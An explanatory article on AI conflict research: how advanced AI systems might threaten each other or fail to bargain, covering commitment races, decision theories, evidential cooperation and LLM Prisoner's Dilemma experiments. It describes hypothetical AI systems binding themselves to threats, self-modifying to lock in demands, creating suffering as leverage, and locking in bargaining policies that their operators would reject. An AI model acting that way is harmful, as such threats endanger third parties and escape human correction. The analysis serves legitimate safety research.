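# Why AI conflict research has been hard to test: speculative decision theory and claims about future bargaining

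## What is AI conflict research?

AI conflict research is the study of how advanced AI systems might threaten one another, fight, or fail to reach deals, and of how people could prevent these outcomes. It is a small branch of AI safety, a field in which most work is about whether an AI system will do what its operators want. Conflict researchers study what happens when several capable systems, serving different people or goals, compete for something they cannot all have.

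Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) defines bargaining broadly, as any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. In its basic case, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each announce a demand and say what they will do if there is no deal. If Alice demands 50% of the resource and Bob demands 70%, the demands are incompatible, and each agent does what it announced, which may be leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

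Fighting usually destroys part of what the parties are fighting about, and carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener as well as the victim. So there is often a deal that everyone would have preferred. A bargaining failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than a deal they could have made. The worry is that powerful AI systems could fail in this way on a very large scale, even if none of them is stupid.

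### A game of Chicken

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for such standoffs, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each must choose Swerve or Dare. For AI systems, Dare could represent committing to a large demand backed by a threat. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

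| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Column does better to dare if Row swerves, getting 5 rather than 3, and to swerve if Row dares, getting 1 rather than −9. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, in which neither player randomises: Row dares and Column swerves, or the reverse. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 2 points by daring instead.

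There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers leave the choice to chance. A driver will only do that willingly if both moves have the same expected payoff. When the opponent dares with probability *q*, the expected payoff is −9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 14*q* for daring and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* for swerving. The two are equal when 12*q* = 2, so *q* = 1/6. Each driver therefore dares one time in six and can expect about 2.67 points. Since they choose independently, they both dare and crash with probability 1/36, a little under 3%, even though neither has made a mistake.

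The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of the three the drivers should play. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and it can lead to a worse outcome than the mixed equilibrium. Row and Column each prefer the equilibrium in which they alone dare. If both dare as a result, they are certain to crash.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the crash to any other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement. Moving from mutual swerving to (5, 1) is not, because Column loses 2 points. Both drivers therefore want to avoid the crash, but they disagree about which other outcome they want. A fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria would give each of them 3 points on average, which is more than 2.67, and neither would gain by defying the result. But they would have to agree to the toss first, and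 a driver who expects the other to give in may hold out for better odds.

If Row tears out its steering wheel in full view of Column, it has made a credible commitment, meaning that it has bound its future conduct in a way that others can verify and so believe. Column's best reply is to swerve, which gives Row a payoff of 5. The commitment achieves nothing if Column cannot see it, and if Column has just done the same, neither can swerve and they crash. An AI system might have subtler ways to commit itself. One example in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) is to deploy a subagent bound to instructions that outsiders can audit.

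### Why capable agents might still fight

Political scientists studied this puzzle long before AI researchers did, since wars between states are also wasteful. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from three explanations for war that James Fearon defended in 1995. The parties may be unable to commit to peace terms, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

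Clifton gives less weight to indivisibility, for a reason he takes from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to each of two countries, a war would cause each of them losses worth 2, and both believe the first country would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the first country and 4 − 2 = 2 to the second. A lottery for the whole territory at the same odds is worth 6 to the first and 4 to the second, because it avoids the losses from fighting. Clifton imagines the countries drawing the result from a war simulator that both trust. The lottery works only if the loser honours the draw and both accept the 0.6 probability, so the problems of commitment and information remain.

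Threats are puzzling because once a target has refused to give in, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's decision. A target who sees this will refuse, so a threatener who expects the refusal has no reason to make the threat. Game theorists formalize this reasoning with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every remaining part of the game, including parts the players never expect to reach. By that standard, rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats.

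Clifton gives several reasons an agent might carry out a threat even when doing so harms its own interests. It may want to build a reputation for following through if it deals with others repeatedly, or it may have used a commitment device to remove its own option to back down. People also often punish others even when it leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Human players typically reject unfair offers. AI systems that learn by interacting with many other agents might pick up similar habits.

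According to Clifton, AI changes what the parties can do. Machines may be better than people at making credible commitments, modifying themselves or building successors, and modelling one another. Any of these abilities could help or hurt. For example, a system that can prove it will honour a treaty can perhaps also prove it will carry out a threat.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), a Center on Long-Term Risk publication on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni respond to the objection that agents clever enough to wage a catastrophic war would also be able to avoid one. They grant that agents could prevent some conflicts by making commitments and disclosing private information. But early competitive pressure may make it risky to adopt the tools for this, and there may be basic computational limits on what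 one agent can verify about another. These tools also wouldn't prevent miscoordination, as in Chicken. And a spiteful agent may prefer fighting to any deal on offer.

They also argue that obedience to human operators may not be enough. A system that sincerely tries to do what its operators want could still lock in a bargaining policy that they would reject on reflection. The three acknowledge that none of this shows AI wars are likely, and they expect the serious disagreements to be about how probable and how large such conflicts are.

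### Three theories of choice

So far each driver has picked the best reply to the other's move. It is less clear that this is the right way to choose when both drivers may be running the same program, which is a practical possibility for AI systems. For example, identical copies of one system could be driving the two cars.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act that causes the best expected results. One driver's choice does not cause the other's, so a CDT driver takes the copy's move as given. It dares whenever it thinks the copy has less than a 1/6 chance of daring.

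An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its own act as evidence about what will happen, and chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that evidence. An EDT driver swerves, because swerving is evidence that the copy will swerve too, for a payoff of 3, while daring is evidence of a crash.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A UDT driver who sees the other driver tear out their steering wheel may still refuse to swerve, if a policy of never giving way to that trick would have deterred enough opponents from trying it.

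The dispute between CDT and EDT goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The puzzle is about an agent whose choice someone else has already predicted. UDT belongs to a newer group that Clifton calls logical decision theories. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky published early versions of these theories in 2009. The choice of theory directly affects bargaining. DiGiovanni, for example, treats resolving to make future decisions by UDT as a commitment in itself.

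### Who does the work

Much of the literature comes from one small organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. CLR announced its new name in March 2020, explaining that the old one had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). By then it had moved to London and hired Clifton as research director.

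The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) exists to reduce suffering risks, or s-risks. An early definition in its *Research* catalogue describes these as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Conflict matters to people concerned about s-risks because a threatener looks for whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target cares about the welfare of others, the most effective threat may be to create suffering on purpose. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI system's own resources from threats against what its human overseers ultimately value, and suspects that the latter could be much worse.

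The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its *About us* statement that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. This ethical view helps explain why CLR gives threats such priority. Someone who rejects it still has reason to care about bargaining failures, since all the parties lose from them.

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which CLR published in January 2020, is the closest thing the field has to a founding research agenda. "Transformative" AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton tagged each of the agenda's six research areas with the disciplines it needs, and included philosophical decision theory for only one of them.

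Two of the areas draw on international relations. In the first, strategy, Clifton asks which distributions of power are least prone to catastrophe and proposes case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware and hostage-taking. The second borrows methods of peaceful bargaining from the study of international crises. Behavioural economics applies where people remain involved, for example as the owners of AI delegates that negotiate for them. Clifton cites a laboratory war game in which subjects went to war much more often when commitments were unenforceable, and asks how people would respond to commitments made by a machine.

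In 2020, machine learning was the area most open to experiment. Researchers were already training artificial agents in simulated social dilemmas, where everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each agent has some reason not to. Clifton sketched a scheme in which two such agents agree on a measure of joint welfare, follow the policies that maximise it, and punish each other for deviating. He also wanted to know which decision theory a trained agent follows in effect, regardless of what its designers intended.

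Acausal reasoning falls under the last area, the foundations of rational agency. Clifton concedes there that the formal tools might be of limited use for the systems people actually build, including black-box learning systems. Elsewhere he warns that naive use of idealised models of rationality could do harm, as some critics say it did in Cold War strategy.

University researchers have also taken up CLR's ideas. Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, went on to Carnegie Mellon University, where he is assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, according to CLR's *Team* list. He and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in a 2021 paper. Their *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2024) sets out an academic programme for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with cooperation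 as its goal. Both men and Clifton were among the more than forty people who co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. CLR now divides its research between safe Pareto improvements and the personas of language models, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

Four ideas from this body of work have proved especially hard to check against evidence:

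- Acausal reasoning means choosing in the light of correlations with other agents' choices that one's own act does not cause.
- A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by binding itself before learning what the others have done.
- A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threateners aim at it and not at what the agent's principal, the party it acts for, really values.
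- A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained before.

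## Does acausal reasoning make any claim that can be observed?

The simplest case of acausal reasoning is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy. Suppose two AI agents run almost the same program. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and neither cares how well the other does. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
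|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Chicken, a CDT agent takes the copy's choice as given. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 1 + 4*q* for defecting and 3*q* for cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, so a CDT agent defects whatever *q* is. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

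An EDT agent's decision depends on the probability *p* that the two choices match, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

The CDT agent and the EDT agent can agree on every fact, including the code, the payoffs and how often such copies match, and still choose differently. It is therefore not obvious what an experiment could show, even when the other agent is a copy rather than a stranger in a distant part of the universe.

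### From copies to distant strangers

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to cooperate with similar agents whom one can never reach, because one's own choice is evidence of theirs. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) sets out the argument in detail. ECL is simpler than acausal trade because it requires only that the agents be similar, whereas agents in acausal trade cooperate because each has a model of the other, such as its source code.

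Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people receive the same letter. Anyone who replies C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and anyone who replies D adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D, yet any individual does $5 better by replying D. The recipients also learn from the letter that they think alike about such problems, so replying C is evidence that many of the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

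Among people, other evidence usually outweighs this effect. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learned to predict the replies and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no further evidence about theirs, so under EDT the player should defect. A player who had committed to cooperating before hearing the prediction, in line with updateless decision theory, would still cooperate. People also have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. Oesterheld concludes that superrationality has few implications for interactions on Earth.

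So the argument needs a much larger population. Several cosmological theories would supply one, and the least exotic is that space is infinite. Some distant civilisations would then contain agents who think about these choices much as people here do but want different things. Suppose a woman who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little of it remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of people elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. An art lover in a world full of art and suffering faces the reverse choice, between a little good by the art lover's own standards and much more by the woman's. If the two decisions are correlated, the woman's generosity is evidence that the art lover will be generous too, and both can expect to gain.

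The correlation between an agent's decision and any one stranger's may be tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with the decision at all, and that cooperating makes each remaining agent only 1% more likely to cooperate. If a billion agents remain, that is still ten million extra cooperators.

Oesterheld also works out an idealised case with *n* perfectly correlated agents. Each can produce *b* units of value for its own goals, or *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If all of them give, each agent benefits from any one gift with probability *k*/*n*. Across *n* gifts, it expects to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc* units, so giving is better whenever *kc* > *b*. The population size *n* cancels out, and an agent's own goals get no extra weight. In practice, Oesterheld recommends promoting moral pluralism and ordinary cooperation, and perhaps most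 importantly making sure that future superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory.

### Dividing the gains without bargaining

Real agents would face asymmetric choices, which makes it unclear how much each should give. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. He shows that the cooperators can reach a Pareto optimal outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. They must therefore arrive at the same weights without communicating. He suggests they could use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Since it follows from a few plausible axioms, distant agents might settle on it independently.

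Nash equilibrium does not help here because it holds everyone else's choice fixed, so agents who cannot affect one another pursue their own goals. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action a player might take has the best expected payoff, conditional on taking it. In the game above, suppose the agent is nearly certain that both will cooperate but would regard its own defection as a sign that the copy was defecting too. The agent then expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

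Treutlein proves that any Pareto improvement on a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution with a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, but also many other outcomes. The theorem shows that cooperation is coherent for agents with suitable beliefs, but it gives little reason to expect one particular compromise.

The gains also depend on the probability each agent assigns to the others existing. In a symmetrical case, two types of agent have different goals, and each agent divides one unit of resources between its own type's goal and the other's. The value an agent produces for a goal is the square root of what it spends on that goal. Let *r* be an agent's probability that any given distant agent belongs to the other type. If everyone gives a share *x* to the other type's goal, an agent expects a value of (1 − *r*)√(1 − *x*) + *r*√*x* from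 each distant agent, compared with 1 − *r* if nobody gives. The share that maximizes this expected value is *r*²/(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²).

When *r* is 1/2, each agent gives away half its resources and everyone gains 41%. When *r* is 1/4, the share falls to 10% and the gain to about 5%. At 1/10, the gain is only 0.6%. Treutlein reports the same roughly quadratic decline in his own square-root example. A lower belief reduces the gain in two ways, since each agent expects less from the others and is also willing to give less. The decline is slower if returns are logarithmic.

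Treutlein leaves two difficulties open. The first is that without actual bargaining, it is hard to say what "no deal" would mean. If the no-deal baseline is one where agents choose threats to strengthen their position, the compromise can be worse than a Nash equilibrium. The second is that a subgroup may do better by leaving the general compromise and forming its own, but its members would have to work out who belongs to it without communicating.

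### Who is correlated with whom?

ECL is worthwhile only if an agent's choices are evidence about the choices of agents with different values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025; listed under 2024 by the Center on Long-Term Risk) doubts that they are. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, there is little to trade, because agents who share one's values are pursuing them anyway. In the example above, *r* would be close to zero. He thinks the problem applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to superintelligent ones as well.

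Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a version of the argument that he wrote in 2023 and no longer fully endorses. He argues that for two agents' decisions to match, they need compatible decision theories, compatible evidence, and similar ways of processing it. Such a match is most likely to come from a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or architecture, which also shapes values. If Alice plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after lunch against her pre-lunch self, and another against a random superrationalist from elsewhere in the universe, her earlier self seems far more likely to match her. Even if correlated strangers exist, Alice would have to know what they want, and if she guesses wrong, she gives up her own goals for nothing.

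Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection and replied that decision theories put few limits on the minds that can use them, so an agent that follows EDT can have almost any values. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL), a FAQ on LessWrong, describes the shared decision more abstractly, as whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone an agent does ECL with. It says that agents are in reasonably similar positions when they make this decision.

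The disagreement is about how much two minds must have in common before one's choice is evidence of the other's. Buhler's lunch example is convincing for detailed decisions that depend on mood and wording, but less so for a single yes-or-no policy, which very different reasoners might reach by the same argument. Nobody can check this for distant civilisations, but a researcher could test a local version with AI systems on Earth by giving copies of one model different goals and counting how often they still choose alike.

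### Questions that observation cannot settle

Whether the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma *ought* to cooperate is a normative question. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's remark that EDT and CDT are "eternally unfalsifiable". Both theories can correctly predict what follows from the action an agent takes, but they disagree about what would have followed from the action it did not take. If the agent cooperates with an exact copy and collects 3, a defender of CDT will say that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have earned 5.

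In *Winning isn't enough*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its 2024 work, Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that the popular response of choosing the theory whose followers win gives very little guidance. Under some definitions of winning, a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational. Under others, the criterion favors an objective that has nothing to do with the agent's ultimate goals, unless one adds further substantive assumptions. They conclude that people must also rely on principles that performance does not justify.

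The payoffs in the game with the near-copy can't settle whether EDT or CDT is better, because any choice of how to compare them already favors one of the theories. Pairs of EDT agents get 3 each and pairs of CDT agents get 1 each, so EDT does better when we compare pairs. But a defender of CDT compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got by switching while the copy's choice stayed the same, and by that measure every cooperator would have done better to switch.

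Evolutionary success would not settle whether agents should follow causal decision theory (CDT). Oesterheld describes a planet where near-copies of agents arise in proportion to the payoffs those agents earn. Agents who cooperate with their near-copies would outbreed CDT agents there, and one could simulate this. The simulation would show which agents spread, but not how an agent that doesn't care about spreading should choose.

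*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Treutlein, looks for a way to act despite the dispute. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, the paper argues that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should follow EDT when the two conflict, even if she finds CDT significantly more likely. This is because more is at stake under EDT in a large universe. Suppose an act sacrifices 1 unit of good here and is evidence of 1,000 units elsewhere. The act is a loss of 1 under CDT and a gain of 999 under EDT. For someone who is 90% confident in CDT, its expected value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 999 = 99. But this calculation works only if the two theories' verdicts can be put on one scale, which is a normative premise too.

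Whether distant agents actually reciprocate is a question of fact, but it can't be tested even in principle, because ECL concerns partners with whom no causal contact is possible. Some of its premises are easier to investigate. Cosmologists can test theories that imply a vast universe, and Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution offer weak evidence about what other civilisations value. Neither kind of evidence would show whether anyone returned a particular favour.

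### Measuring how a system reasons

The way a particular person or machine reasons does affect behavior that can be observed. Oesterheld discusses experiments in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told some players of a Prisoner's Dilemma what the other player had done. Players defected 97% of the time when told the other had defected, 84% when told the other had cooperated, and 63% when told nothing. A selfish CDT agent would defect in all three cases. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the other player's has a reason to cooperate only while the other choice is unknown, which fits the pattern. The standard explanation is that people are irrational, and these figures alone can't rule it out.

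*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about artificial agents that learn by trial and error how much reward each action brings. One of its examples is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the box is full.

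In the learners' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, here the probability *p* that it takes one box, and fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 or 5. The expected reward is 10*p* for one-boxing and 10*p* + 5 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is 5 better at any fixed *p*. But the expected reward of the whole policy is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is always taking one box, which gives a reward of 10.

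Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is best for an agent with that policy. This holds if the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a learner that settles on a policy earns 5, half of what it could have earned.

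In one simulation, learners played a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, against an opponent who played each move as often as the learner did. Some learners kept drifting from one move to another and never settled. In another game, the learner chose between two cities while Death tried to predict its choice. It reliably found the best policy, picking one city two-thirds of the time, as long as its randomness faded slowly enough.

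These results depend on the design of the learner. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on agents that value whole policies instead of single actions. These agents tend to learn what EDT would recommend. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent for Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case over a set of possible environments. The results also depend on the predictor. If it forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task in which one-boxing visibly earns more.

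Language models pick up ideas about decision theory from text, so researchers can also question them directly. Oesterheld and co-authors built a dataset of Newcomb-like questions to do this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first establishing, in 2025, that more capable models tend to favour EDT. The paper also quotes a 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found the same correlation. This correlation describes the models, and would support EDT only if more capable models also had better judgement on a question about which experts disagree.

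A model may not act on the view it states. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials for each decision. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when the similarity score was 80%, and it went back to always defecting at higher scores.

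The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. Appeals to their own payoffs were common throughout, while appeals to the common good were rare. Superrational arguments became more frequent as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of reasoning traces.

It is harder to infer a decision theory from the point at which a model switches. The 5/7 threshold is correct if a copy that doesn't match makes the opposite choice. The models in the study most often assumed that such a copy would defect. On that assumption, with the payoffs in the table above, defecting always earns 1, and cooperating is better once the chance of a match passes 1/3. Some of the models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave no number, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Part of the effect may therefore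 come from the mention of similarity rather than any calculation about it.

### How much conflict research needs acausal reasoning

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL says that ECL is not currently a research priority there, and the main problems in conflict research can be stated without it. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. This commitment race involves only ordinary causes and effects, and two CDT agents could end up in it. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't mention correlated choices either.

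Decision theory becomes relevant again when we ask whether agents would want to adopt such an improvement. DiGiovanni leaves open which attitudes to decision theory would affect the incentive to adopt it, and adds that those attitudes are not self-correcting. He also raises the more speculative possibility that advanced systems could make their commitments depend on the decision theory behind each other's commitments. Acausal reasoning would matter most directly if two copies of one model bargained for different owners, and an experimenter could observe both sides of that bargaining.

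## What is a commitment race, and why expect one?

In the game of Chicken, the first driver to tear out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that advanced AI systems could end up in the same position when they bargain. Kokotajlo labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". In September 2020 he added that he now considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

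The argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and says they are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. When they face a credible threat, they will give in because that has better consequences than resisting, unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

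Learning about an opponent can weaken an agent's position. An agent that discovers its opponent has locked in a large demand will settle for what is left, and would have done better to lock in its own demand earlier. It might also predict the opponent's demand just by thinking about it, with the same result. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which agents learn and commit, not on clock time. Since thinking can reveal the opponent's demand, each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

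Kokotajlo sketches how this could end in disaster. Two AIs think about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

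Both standards are reasonable, but they can produce very different divisions. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 90 servers, and Alice could use all of them while Bob could use only 45. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them 45 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 60 and Bob 30, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If Bob has bound himself to the first standard and Alice to the second, their demands add up to 105 servers.

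The idea of a commitment race is older than the term. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other, his slave, escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The bomber later forgets this, makes his usual threat to get a coconut, and blows them both up when he is ignored. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

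One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that a person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system might be able to make one just by altering its code. An AI's commitments might also be easier to believe, and some AI bullies would be harder to retaliate against. He adds that people do fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority can stop them. He argues that the stakes justify much more thought, but doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

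### Two demands for 60%

Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over a resource worth 100, and each can lock in a demand for 60% of it. If only one locks in, the other accepts the remaining 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly. If both do, the resulting conflict leaves them with nothing.

| | Bob waits | Bob locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Alice locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

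Let *q* be the probability that Bob locks in before he can see what Alice has done. Alice's expected payoff is 60(1 − *q*) if she locks in and 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 10*q* if she waits. Locking in is better only when *q* is below 0.2.

If Alice and Bob each put *q* at 0.05, each expects 57 from locking in and 49.5 from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing. If each puts *q* at 0.5, each expects 30 from locking in and 45 from waiting, so both wait and get 50. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the two systems end up in conflict or split evenly depends only on what they believed beforehand.

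The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the demand is for 90 rather than 60, an agent that waits may be left with 10, and locking in is better whenever *q* is below 0.8. If conflict leaves each side with 20 instead of nothing, the threshold for the original demand rises from 0.2 to 1/3.

The longer it takes to verify a commitment, the more likely two systems are to make commitments that clash. Suppose each system will commit at a random moment in the next ten days unless it has already seen the other's commitment. If verification takes one day, they clash only when the two moments are less than a day apart. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With a five-day delay it is 75%, and with instant verification it is zero. But a system that wants to avoid committing second will commit earlier. If both commit on the first day, even a one-day delay guarantees a clash.

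Kokotajlo's argument gives a reason to commit early. It doesn't specify the delay, the agents' prior beliefs or *q*, and without them nobody can forecast how often AI systems would clash.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they face an opponent who seems committed. In his example, two players split $10 in an Ultimatum Game. The other player insists on $6, but Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so demanding $6 earns slightly less than demanding $5, no matter how early the player commits to it.

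If Bob followed this policy in the 60% game, Alice would expect just under 50 from locking in, even if she were sure that Bob had not locked in. Waiting would be at least as good. When Bob meets an agent that has already committed, he expects about 33 under this policy, instead of the 40 he would get by conceding. He accepts that loss to make such commitments unprofitable, which works only if other agents anticipate his policy.

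Yudkowsky's policy isn't consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, since it sometimes turns down the better remaining option. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the word "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but he worried about the AI systems people will actually build. Experts asked today to explain rationality would offer CDT, EDT or Nash equilibrium, and developers might build those in. A young system might also pick up bad bargaining habits from its surroundings and get caught in a race before it could improve itself.

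Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know how either, and that he had been describing properties a solution would need.

Another objection in the same discussion was that a driver could put on a blindfold, so the other would gain nothing by tearing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the driver must then act on whatever they believed beforehand, and two drivers might each expect the other not to be wearing one.

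DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the commitment race problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt this policy, or if the other agent best-responds to it. But an agent that adopts the policy is itself refusing to best-respond, to avoid being exploited. Its opponent may have already committed to a larger demand and refuse to best-respond for the same reason.

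DiGiovanni also discusses a gentler fallback proposed by Yudkowsky. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until they meet. Neither gains by exaggerating what is fair, and both avoid the worst conflicts. But it is hard to get both sides to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy accepts the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging fight and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

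This stems from a disagreement about whether general intelligence brings skill at bargaining. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, where the parties want the same outcome and need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, where they want different outcomes. Conditional commitments can solve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a program can cooperate if and only if the other program does, but they don't settle how two agents should divide a resource. Success at single-agent tasks also doesn't show that an agent will bargain well, because the best way to bargain depends on the other party. Two highly capable systems that learned from different opponents may have learned incompatible habits.

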